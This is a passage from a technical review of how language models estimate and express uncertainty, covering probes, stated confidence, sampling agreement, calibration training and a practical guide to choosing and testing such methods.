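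Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that models contain accurate information about their chances of answering correctly but don't use it when they state their confidence. They measured how often Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answered each question correctly in 50 attempts. They trained one probe to predict this accuracy from the activations at the end of the prompt, and another to predict stated confidence. On new questions, the probes for Qwen2.5-7B explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence. But the two probes used almost perpendicular directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction.

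A cosine near 0 is weak evidence on its own, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. Miao and Ungar therefore also found ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence. The two sets were about as far apart as two random sets would be. Removing the ten directions for accuracy left 96 to 99% of the ability to predict stated confidence.

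The models in that study rated their chance of solving a problem without solving it, so their ratings could not depend on an answer. Gemma's ratings did depend on reading an answer, so a rating given after an answer may be more closely related to accuracy than that study's results suggest.

When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the directions for confidence and accuracy pointed in opposite ways, with a cosine as low as −0.63. When it asked only for a rating, the cosine reached +0.26. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination. But the prompt told the model to write the rating before the solution, and they recorded the activations before the model had written anything. The written reasoning therefore could not have caused the change, though the instruction to solve the problem may have.

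One remedy is to steer the stated number towards the accuracy probe's estimate. On mathematics problems, this lowered Mistral's calibration error from 0.351 to 0.033. The stated number then reflects the probe's estimate, which is useful, but the method requires access to the model's internals.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. The pattern held in four ordinary models and four reasoning models. Activations after the answer already indicated whether the model would abstain, before the prompt offered that choice. On this reading, "1912, 80%" means that the model is ready to commit to 1912. This would also fit the results of Kumaran and colleagues, whose experiments located a signal but did not establish that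 it tracks correctness.

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), models from four families stated higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36. Meyer and colleagues found that two newer models stated higher confidence in correct answers than in wrong ones on TriviaQA. But when they checked 100 claims in biographies, confidence was only modestly higher for claims supported by the evidence than for those contradicted by it. A good result on short factual questions may therefore not carry over to longer texts.

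### Asking for all the possible answers

A rating describes one answer, but a model could also describe its whole output distribution in a sentence, such as "probably 1912, possibly 1913". *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this, using a score called SelfReflect.

SelfReflect measures how close a summary comes to being as informative as the answers it summarises. A program draws 50 answers at temperature 1, then draws further answers and hides one word at a time in them. A second model predicts each hidden word twice, once given the summary and once given the 50 answers. The score is the average distance between the two sets of probabilities, so lower is better. In the bridge example, the summary "1913" would make the second model put too much probability on that year, and a summary that added 1850 would make it put some probability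 on a year the first model never gives.

In 94.2% of cases, SelfReflect scored complete summaries better than ones that left out some possibilities or details. Its agreement with the majority of human raters was almost as high as the raters' agreement with each other.

Kirchhof and colleagues then compared several ways of producing a summary, on 1,000 questions from each of three factual question sets. The table gives scores multiplied by 1,000:

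| Model | Greedy answer only | Asked for all possible answers | Reasoned about them first | Shown 20 of its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Asking a model for all the possible answers usually gave a worse description than its greedy answer alone, and reasoning about them first made it worse still. Models trained to reason did no better. On a scale where lower is better, Qwen3 32B scored 96 when asked for all possibilities, 93 for the greedy answer and 85 after seeing 20 samples. The summaries models wrote from samples were about as good as the ones people wrote from samples.

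The greedy answer is hard to beat because it is the ideal summary when all the samples agree. On 36% of questions, Qwen2.5 72B's reasoned summaries gave several answers even though its samples contained only one. The greedy answer had the opposite fault on 46% of questions, giving only one answer when the samples contained several.

The added alternatives misdescribe the model's behaviour, but some of them are correct. On Natural Questions, the right answer appeared in 74.1% of reasoned summaries, compared with 71.3% of greedy answers and 76.0% of summaries based on samples. The models may partly be answering a different question, "What could the answer be?", which calls for every plausible candidate, including ones they would never choose.

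These results are compatible with those of Kumaran and colleagues, because a network can store an assessment of the answer it has just read without having a list of the answers it might have given instead. A program still has to sample or use beam search to get such a list.

### Reasoning before the rating

A long chain of thought can bring up several candidates before the model settles on one. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested whether this improves stated confidence. They gave 270 questions to DeepSeek R1-32B, a reasoning model, and controlled the length of its reasoning. A program cut the reasoning off when it reached a set length and added the word "Wait" when the model tried to stop too soon. The model then gave an answer and a confidence. For comparison, they computed semantic entropy from ten answers without reasoning:

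| Method | Tokens per question | Facts, accuracy | Facts, AUROC | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | about 15 | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence after reasoning | about 220 | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | about 180 to 240 | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

On factual questions, reasoning barely changed accuracy but greatly improved the confidence ratings. Across all questions, AUROC rose from 0.56 without reasoning to as much as 0.88 with long reasoning. But the model remained overconfident. After a few hundred tokens of reasoning, its confidence still averaged about 80% for wrong answers, compared with about 95% for right ones.

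Podolak and Verma then gave DeepSeek's reasoning to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it predict DeepSeek's answer. When the reasoning was about 3,400 tokens long, the uncertainty in these predictions identified DeepSeek's mistakes with an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own ratings. They conclude that DeepSeek's stated confidence merely summarises the alternatives in the text, and that the model has no hidden confidence to report.

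The reader's success shows only that the text contains enough information for a good rating, not that DeepSeek's rating came from the text. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often ranked answers differently. GPT-4o-mini may also have recognised some mistakes from its own training. And a poor rating without reasoning doesn't prove that the network contains no better signal. In the experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma was told not to reason, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.71.

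Reasoning improved the ratings here, although it often makes the answer token's probability less informative. Unlike that probability, a rating can reflect the candidates rejected during the reasoning. This advantage disappears if the reasoning contains no serious rival to the answer. Tian and colleagues also found no benefit from reasoning in older chat models.

### Matching words to the model's own uncertainty

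A statement can describe a model's uncertainty accurately and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a model gives the same answer in 98% of its samples, and answers like that are right 60% of the time. A statement of near certainty would then describe the model accurately, but the calibrated confidence would be 60%.

Researchers call the match between expressed and internal confidence faithful calibration. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measure it for each response:

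faithfulness = 1 − average over claims of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

A language model rates how decisive each claim sounds, from 0 to 1. The internal confidence is the share of 20 further responses that are consistent with the claim. In the bridge example, the plain statement "It opened in 1912" has a decisiveness of 1 and an internal confidence of 0.45, so its faithfulness is 0.45. If "It may have opened in 1912" had a decisiveness of 0.5, its faithfulness would be 0.95.

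Across 16 models and ten datasets, the models' wording mostly failed to match their internal confidence, and a simple instruction to express uncertainty helped only slightly. Methods designed to match confidence to accuracy sometimes reduced faithfulness, as you would expect from the example of 98% and 60%. Prompts that told the models to reflect on their own confidence improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

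The scores are harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues report that they generated the 20 responses with beam search, yet the formula counts each response equally. The share of beams that give an answer can differ greatly from the share of random samples that give it. If a model gave "1912" a probability of 0.99 and the other 19 beams named other years, the formula would put the internal confidence near 0.05.

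A model might also use words consistently but not as people do. If "perhaps" always went with an internal confidence of 0.9, for example, a user could learn to translate it. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for such consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each expression, they averaged the internal confidence of the sentences containing it, then used the average to predict the internal confidence of new ones.

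The average error was 0.08 to 0.16 within a dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The averages for different expressions were also close together. Much of the apparent stability in their order across datasets came from sentences with no hedge. Without these sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So the presence of a hedge gives some information about a model's uncertainty, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" gives much less.

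### Training a model to report its confidence

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should train models to describe themselves in ways that match their behaviour, for example by stating calibrated confidence. The stated number can mean either how often the model gives an answer or how often that answer is right, depending on which one the model was trained to match.

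Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, set out to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply a confidence that would otherwise take ten samples to measure. Before training, the model gave nearly every answer the maximum confidence, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.554. Cacioli drew ten answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions and set a target confidence for each question, from 5% if none of the ten was right to 95% if all were. He then trained the model to write its most common answer followed by that question's target confidence.

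He had registered his plan before collecting any data. Under the plan, he kept only the 1,107 questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false statements. Nearly all the remaining targets were high, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. AUROC fell to 0.509, accuracy fell by 7.6 points, and the plan's rules required him to stop.

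Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, which wasn't in the plan. On 1,000 new questions, AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets in random order stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the targets and not from practice with the format. But the new model almost always stated either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%, so the ratings were still far too extreme. Its accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

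Cacioli compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for agreement among ten samples, and concludes that training preserved about three quarters of the information in the samples. But the 0.999 is circular, because his score counts how many of the ten samples are correct, which requires the answer key. Ten identical wrong answers score 0 by his count, though their actual agreement rate is 1. The 0.999 mostly reflects the fact that a model tends to answer a question correctly if it usually does so. It doesn't measure how well agreement predicts correctness, so the estimate of three quarters has no basis.

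The training targets also came from the answer key, so the model learned to report its chance of being right rather than its agreement rate. Better comparisons are the entropy of the first token, which had an AUROC of 0.701, and probes on the original model's activations, the best of which reached 0.837. The trained ratings beat the entropy but not the best probe.

Reinforcement learning can reward good ratings directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model reason, answer and state a confidence q, and then give it the reward

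reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second part is the Brier score. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals p². The model therefore also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If 1912 has a 45% chance of being correct, stating 45% earns 0.20 on average, while stating 95% earns −0.05.

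The reward for correctness matters because, under the Brier score alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0. With the combined reward, that strategy earns 0, which is less than p² for any answer that could be right. If the logarithmic rule replaced the Brier score, the absurd answer could again be the better choice. An answer with a 45% chance of being right, given with 45% confidence, would earn 0.45 − 0.69 = −0.24 on average, while the absurd answer would still earn 0.

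Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the passages needed to answer them, and also tested it on six other question sets:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
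| Same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The combined reward made the ratings much more useful while barely reducing accuracy. Calibration was much worse on the other question sets than on HotpotQA, though still better than with the alternatives. In a similar experiment on mathematics, the separate classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not improve AUROC on Qwen3-8B, which already wrote mostly high ratings. Damani and colleagues started from a base model, which may explain the difference.

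Their model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving the number. Omitting this analysis raised the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09, and adding it to the model trained for correctness alone lowered the ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore improved calibration far more than the analysis did, although both models still reasoned about the question.

When the trained model gave different answers to the same HotpotQA question, its confidences in them added up to about 1, as they should when only one answer can be right. On other question sets, the total was often higher. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the method by training a model to list several answers in one reply, each with a confidence, and averaging the squared errors over the list. These confidences also estimate whether an answer is correct, so a model trained this way could give 1913 in most of its samples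 and still learn to state a confidence of 40% in it.

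## Knowledge that no decoding method brings out

Suppose the bridge opened in 1931, and the model gives that year a probability of one in ten thousand. Greedy decoding won't return it, a short beam search probably won't either, and a thousand random samples have a 90% chance of missing it. If they all miss it, any score based on those answers compares only wrong years. But the model might rate 1931 above the other years if the prompt included it. In that case, the network would contain information that doesn't appear in those answers.

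### Knowledge as the ability to rank answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, propose a way to measure such knowledge. They pair every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and use a scoring function to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

A tie counts as a failure. In the original bridge example, if 1912 is correct, there are two right texts and three wrong ones, which makes six pairs. The last column gives invented scores for a second scoring function:

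| Text | Correct? | Sequence probability | Second score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| In 1912 | Yes | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1913 | No | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 1915 | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1920 | No | 0.10 | 0.10 |

By sequence probability, both right texts rank above 1915 and 1920 but below 1913, so K is 4/6, or 0.67. The second score ranks all six pairs correctly, so K is 1, which Gekhman and colleagues call full knowledge.

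K resembles AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question. A score that depended only on how easy the question was would be the same for every answer to it, so its K would be 0.

The definition allows two kinds of scoring function. External functions, such as sequence probability and P(True), use only the model's output probabilities. Internal functions can also use the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal function gives a significantly higher average K than any external one.

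### A thousand samples per question

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions. The questions asked who someone was married to, who wrote a book, which company made a product or which record label represented a musician. Each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 random samples per question at temperature 1, and a larger model graded the answers. If the reference answer was missing from the samples, the researchers added it.

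The internal function was a probe, a small classifier that read the activations after the question and a proposed answer and estimated whether the answer was correct. Its K was higher than that of every external function for all three models and all four types of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of P(True), which was always the best external function. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

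One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never generated the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". With two right and four wrong candidates, K was 3/8 for sequence probability, 5/8 for P(True) and 8/8 for the probe. The probe ranked both right answers above every wrong one, but it scored them only 0.465 and 0.080, so it did not rate either as likely to be right. Both right answers repeat a word from the question, so the perfect ranking is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than it seems.

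On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The model might still generate such an answer if sampled more, since an answer with a probability of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. But few applications could draw enough samples to find such answers reliably.

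Better scoring of the sampled answers helped only a little. Averaged over the models, greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of the questions, the most common sample on 22.0%, and the sample with the highest probe score on 23.7%. When the researchers made sure the reference answer was among the candidates, the probe's choice was right on 32.0%. Most of the gain over greedy decoding came from including correct answers that sampling had missed.

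### Agreement among wrong answers

When every sample is wrong, the agreement rate measures only how often the model gives its most common wrong answer. If 600 of 1,000 samples name one wrong author and 400 name another, the rate is 0.6, whether or not the probe would rank the true author first. Semantic entropy has the same limitation.

A model that gets a question wrong every time may give scattered answers or repeat the same one. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, call these cases "dispersed wrong" and "stably wrong", and found both when Llama 3 8B answered TriviaQA questions ten times each. They propose a confidence score that is 0 for ten different wrong answers and 0.25 for ten identical ones, although accuracy is 0 in both cases. The score measures how committed the model is to an answer, and calculating it requires the answer key.

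### What the probe might have learned

The probe learned from answers labelled right or wrong, so its success doesn't prove that the model represents correctness. The probe could have memorised facts from its training data, or learned a feature that correlates with right answers.

Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions against this. They removed test questions from the training set and, for the questions about marriages, made sure that no person in a training question was the answer to a test question or the reverse. They trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, pairing its correct greedy answer with a wrong answer to the same question, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising easy questions. The probe was also a simple linear classifier trained on 2,000 questions, so its training is very unlikely to have taught it whom the unrelated people in the test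 had married.

The training pairs still differed in more than correctness. The right answer came from greedy decoding, while the wrong one came from sampling at a temperature of 2, which makes improbable text more likely. The probe may therefore have partly learned to recognise probable answers. That wouldn't explain the 9%, though, because favouring probable answers would lower the score of an answer the model never generates. A useful further test would be to add an equally rare wrong answer and measure how often the probe ranks it first.

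Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes, as in the experiments on stated confidence.

A later study suggests that finding such knowledge may not require access to the activations. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's own scores for "YES" and "NO" already had an AUROC of 0.887. That difference always favoured "YES" but tended to be larger for valid conclusions, so raising the threshold for a "YES" answer increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. For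 the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the score difference.

A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves K unchanged. The tasks also differ, since *Inside-Out* requires facts from memory, while the other task supplies all the premises. Still, a poor final answer doesn't show that the output probabilities lack the information.

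When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, ten visible features, such as length and format, predicted correctness better than a probe did (AUROC 0.947 versus 0.818 for the 4-billion-parameter model). The short names in *Inside-Out* offer fewer such clues, but its external functions don't rule them out.

### Predicting errors in one pass

Probes can also substitute for sampling and use less computation. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains linear probes to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low. Training requires many sampled answers per question but doesn't require knowing the correct ones. Once trained, a probe needs only one pass through the network and can run before the model writes an answer. But even a perfect prediction of semantic entropy would miss errors that the model repeats in every sample.

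Other probes predict correctness directly. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, collected 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia and asked five models about each one eight times in Arabic and eight times in English. For three of the models, they trained a probe on the activations at the end of the question. It separated facts the model usually got right from those it never got right with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.95. This test left out the facts in between, which are harder to classify.

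Such a probe may detect little more than how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used one model's activations to predict whether another model would answer correctly, and usually did about as well as with the second model's own activations. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of the factual questions, so signs that a question was hard for one helped predict whether the other would answer correctly. On questions that only one of the two answered correctly, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. A model's activations therefore hold some information about its factual recall that another model's do not, but much less than the accuracy of an ordinary probe suggests.

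Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that probes detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it strongly associates the two. To identify such errors, the team stopped information from the subject's name reaching later tokens and measured how much the output probabilities changed. They classed an error as driven by an association if the change was larger than the average for right answers.

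For Llama 3 8B, a probe distinguished right answers from association-driven errors with an AUROC of only 0.69, compared with 0.93 for other errors. The answer's probability did worse, at 0.49 and 0.86 respectively. Association-driven errors made up 16% of all errors and were more common for well-known subjects, so a test of mostly obscure facts can make a probe look more reliable than it would be in ordinary use.

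Probes often do worse on new kinds of questions, too. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to keep a probe from relying on an answer's length or style. They added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that label was right. Both labels followed right and wrong answers equally often, so neither the answer's length nor the label was informative alone. After training on TriviaQA, a non-linear probe had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.74 on one new question set and 0.57 to 0.68 on another.

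This design doesn't remove every shortcut. If short answers are more often right, a non-linear probe can learn to accept "True" after a short answer and "False" after a long one. A linear probe can't combine the two clues itself, so its results are better evidence. The linear method that did best on TriviaQA had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.70 on one new set and 0.56 to 0.66 on the other. Some signal seems to carry over, but it is too weak to rely on without a new test.

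The type of text used to train a probe also matters. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, object that earlier studies often used artificial true and false statements, and that results on these poorly predict how well probes work on text that models write themselves. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests probes and P(True) on statements reworded to look less like the model's training text, and concludes that these signals rely on superficial resemblance to that text.

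### Producing an answer and recognising one

To produce an answer, a model has to give the answer's first token a high enough probability using only the question, but to recognise one it can read the whole answer first and use whatever it has learned about it. In *Inside-Out*, P(True) ranked answers better than sequence probability in every comparison, so part of this difference is visible without a probe.

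The order in which the parts of a fact appeared in training may be one cause. If the training text says that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, the model learns to get from the band to the club. The question "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?" requires it to get from the club to the band. If the prompt offers Oasis as a candidate, the model can start from the band's name and check whether the club fits.

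Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using questions that followed the order of the original text and questions that reversed it. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original order, but 74% when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than original-order ones for any model, and they were easier for nine. Multiple choice makes guessing easier in both directions, so the comparison supports the idea that models can recognise some facts they can't readily produce.

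Their headline result is harder to interpret. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but models of this class failed to recall 25 to 33% without reasoning. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests that supplied the original passage, but as known only if it passed all four question tests. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test and the results were independent, it would be counted as storing 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%. Real results are correlated, so this effect is probably smaller, but some of the gap between stored and known facts comes from the definitions.

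Aijaz and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about the much rarer facts they tested. For 91% to 98% of the facts they classed as unknown, the models never gave a right answer in eight samples, and the researchers infer that the knowledge is missing. But an answer with a probability of 5% has a 66% chance of not appearing in eight samples, and they didn't test whether the models could recognise the right answer among candidates. The models may well lack most of these facts, but eight samples can't establish that.

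Training provides evidence that doesn't depend on a probe. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded models for correct factual answers given without reasoning, then tested them on different facts. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Across the models and question sets, the trained models also correctly answered 6 to 13% of the questions for which 128 samples taken before training had contained no right answer. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, but the original models could usually produce the newly recalled facts when allowed 256 samples. This suggests that most of those facts had been accessible before training but unlikely to be sampled.

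Reasoning can bring out such answers without further training. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in three models and drew up to 100 answers to each question. With reasoning on, more questions received at least one right answer. Part of the benefit came from extra computation. On one question set, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The content of the reasoning also helped. With reasoning off, giving the model a short list of related facts from the reasoning recovered most of the improvement. But when those facts were false, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

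A program can also supply the missing answer by taking candidates from a search engine, a database or another model. The original model then rates these candidates and its own answers in separate calls, as in DINCo. Suppose every sampled answer is 1912, but a second model proposes 1931. If the original model rates 1931 at 0.7 and 1912 at 0.4, there is reason to look up the date even though all the samples agree.

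## Choosing a method and testing it

The methods need different kinds of access and fail on different questions, so users have to choose one for a particular task and test it on that task. This takes six steps.

### Step 1: find out what the model allows

Merdjanovska and colleagues list OpenAI, Claude and Amazon's Bedrock among the commercial services that withhold token probabilities, although OpenAI has returned them for some models, including GPT-4.1. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, warns that support for settings differs between models, "particularly for newer reasoning models". GPT-5.4, for example, accepts a temperature and returns token probabilities only with reasoning switched off. According to EvoLink, a reseller, reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra, so it's worth checking whether that model returns token probabilities before planning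 to use them.

Some recent Claude models no longer accept a temperature setting either, and services differ in how they handle requests that include one. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to many models, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, silently ignores the setting for Claude Sonnet 5. A program that sets the temperature to 0 there gets an ordinary random sample and may treat it as the greedy answer.

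Asking for the name of any city twenty times at temperature 0 is a simple way to check whether a service applies the temperature setting. If the replies vary widely, the service is probably ignoring it. An occasional difference is weak evidence, because Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, found that identical requests at temperature 0 gave different answers to one of 60 mathematics problems. A service that fixes the temperature at 1 still allows agreement between repeated answers to be measured, but it doesn't allow greedy decoding.

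### Step 2: match the method to the task

| Method | Calls per question | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 1 | Token probabilities | Long answers and answers with many wordings look doubtful |
| Beam search | 1 search, about 5 beams | Control over decoding | Covers little of the distribution when answers are long |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | 5 to 100 | Text | Misses errors that every sample repeats |
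| Reworded or reordered prompts | 4 to 10 | Text | Misses errors that survive every version |
| Stated confidence | 1 | Text | Often gives nearly every answer a high number |
| P(True) | 2 | Text, or token probabilities for finer scores | May rate a rival answer just as highly |
| Ratings of rival answers | About 10 | Text, but better with token probabilities | Misses errors the model rates far above the alternatives |
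| Probe | 1 | Activations and training data | Often does worse on new kinds of questions |

For short answers with one correct meaning, sequence probability is the natural first choice if the service provides it. If the model reasons at length first, agreement between separate chains or stated confidence is a better candidate than the probability of the answer token. Questions with several right answers are harder for every method, so any score needs a separate test on them. A long text usually contains many claims, and a single score for the whole text doesn't show which ones are wrong.

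The compute budget matters most when answers are long. Merdjanovska and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on classification tasks, where the answer is only a label. Adding a stated confidence took 1.7 times as much compute as the label alone, four samples took 4 times as much, and four samples that each included a confidence took 6.8 times as much. If the model writes a thousand tokens of reasoning first, stating a confidence adds almost no compute, but four samples still take four times as much as one.

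### Why the comparisons disagree

Published comparisons can't settle the choice, because token probabilities, agreement and stated confidence have each come first in at least one of them.

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* tested one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on four sets of questions. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared ten methods on eleven models, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GPT-4o, but left out agreement. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine reasoning models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Nemotron families on mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table gives AUROCs, with the number of samples in brackets:

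| Study | Models and questions | Token probabilities | Agreement | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* | Llama 3.2 3B, TriviaQA | 0.841 | 0.793 (5) | 0.700 |
| Xia and colleagues | Eleven models, TriviaQA | 0.70 | Not tested | 0.60 |
| Meyer and colleagues | DeepSeek Flash, TriviaQA | Not tested | 0.765 (3) | 0.956 |
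| Meyer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5, TriviaQA | Not tested | 0.790 (3) | 0.937 |
| Merdjanovska and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, four classification sets | 0.623 | 0.573 (4) | 0.661 |
| Zollo and colleagues | Nine reasoning models, five sets | 0.655 | 0.836 (100) | 0.635 |

Studies disagree about how well agreement between repeated samples indicates a model's uncertainty, and the number of samples probably explains much of the difference. Agreement ranked first with 100 samples, but it did worse than stated confidence in two of the three studies that used three to five.

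The quality of stated confidence also depends on the model. On TriviaQA, it was mediocre in the small or older models and excellent in DeepSeek Flash and Sonnet 5. The improvement may be real, but its size is uncertain because each of those two models made fewer than ten mistakes.

Token probabilities did much worse in the tests by Zollo and colleagues, whose models reasoned before answering. Their score averaged the token probabilities over the whole response, including the reasoning. Averaging over only the answer's tokens gave an even lower AUROC, 0.622.

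Some comparisons also score different answers for each method. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B was right 61% of the time when the researchers scored it by sequence probability, but only 50% of the time when the prompt also asked for a confidence. The difference between 0.841 and 0.700 therefore reflects different answers as well as different methods. The study's calibration results are even harder to interpret, because the researchers rescaled sequence probabilities using the lowest and nearly the highest score in the test set. The calibration error therefore depends on which questions the test set contains.

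The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two methods. For Qwen3-32B, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than the label's probability but a slightly smaller area under the accuracy-rejection curve.

A sensible response is to pick two or three affordable methods and compare them on the same answers to one's own questions.

### Step 3: collect labelled questions and check the labels

The test questions should come from the task itself, and the number the model gets wrong matters more than the total. For an AUROC of 0.8, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of 0.12 to 0.17 with 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and about 0.04 to 0.05 with 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong.

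A test of second attempts needs enough wrong first answers to detect an improvement. Sethi tested whether a low confidence score could trigger a useful second attempt, using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 GSM8K problems, but the model's first answers were wrong on only four. In a paired test, only questions whose outcome changes provide evidence. Five changes would all go in the same direction by chance with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, so even if every change is an improvement, significance at the usual 0.05 level takes six. Fixing all four errors would therefore not have produced a significant result.

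Errors in the answer key can make a good confidence score look bad. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, states an average confidence of 90%, and ranks every right answer above every wrong one. If the key marks five of the right answers as wrong, at random, accuracy appears to be 85% and the model looks overconfident. The AUROC drops from 1 to 0.83, because the five mislabelled answers rank no lower than the other right answers. When Meyer and colleagues checked every answer marked wrong in their TriviaQA test, four of DeepSeek's 14 apparent errors and three of Sonnet's 12 turned out to be right, including one where the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors instead of eight.

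Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise measured accuracy but never lower it, so a fairer audit also checks a random sample of the answers marked right. A language model can do the first round of grading, but its reliability varies with the task. Xia and colleagues found that GPT-4o's judgments of short answers agreed well with those of two people. When Meyer and colleagues used Sonnet 5 to compare biographical claims with Wikipedia articles, it marked 20 claims as contradicted, and 15 of those labels were wrong.

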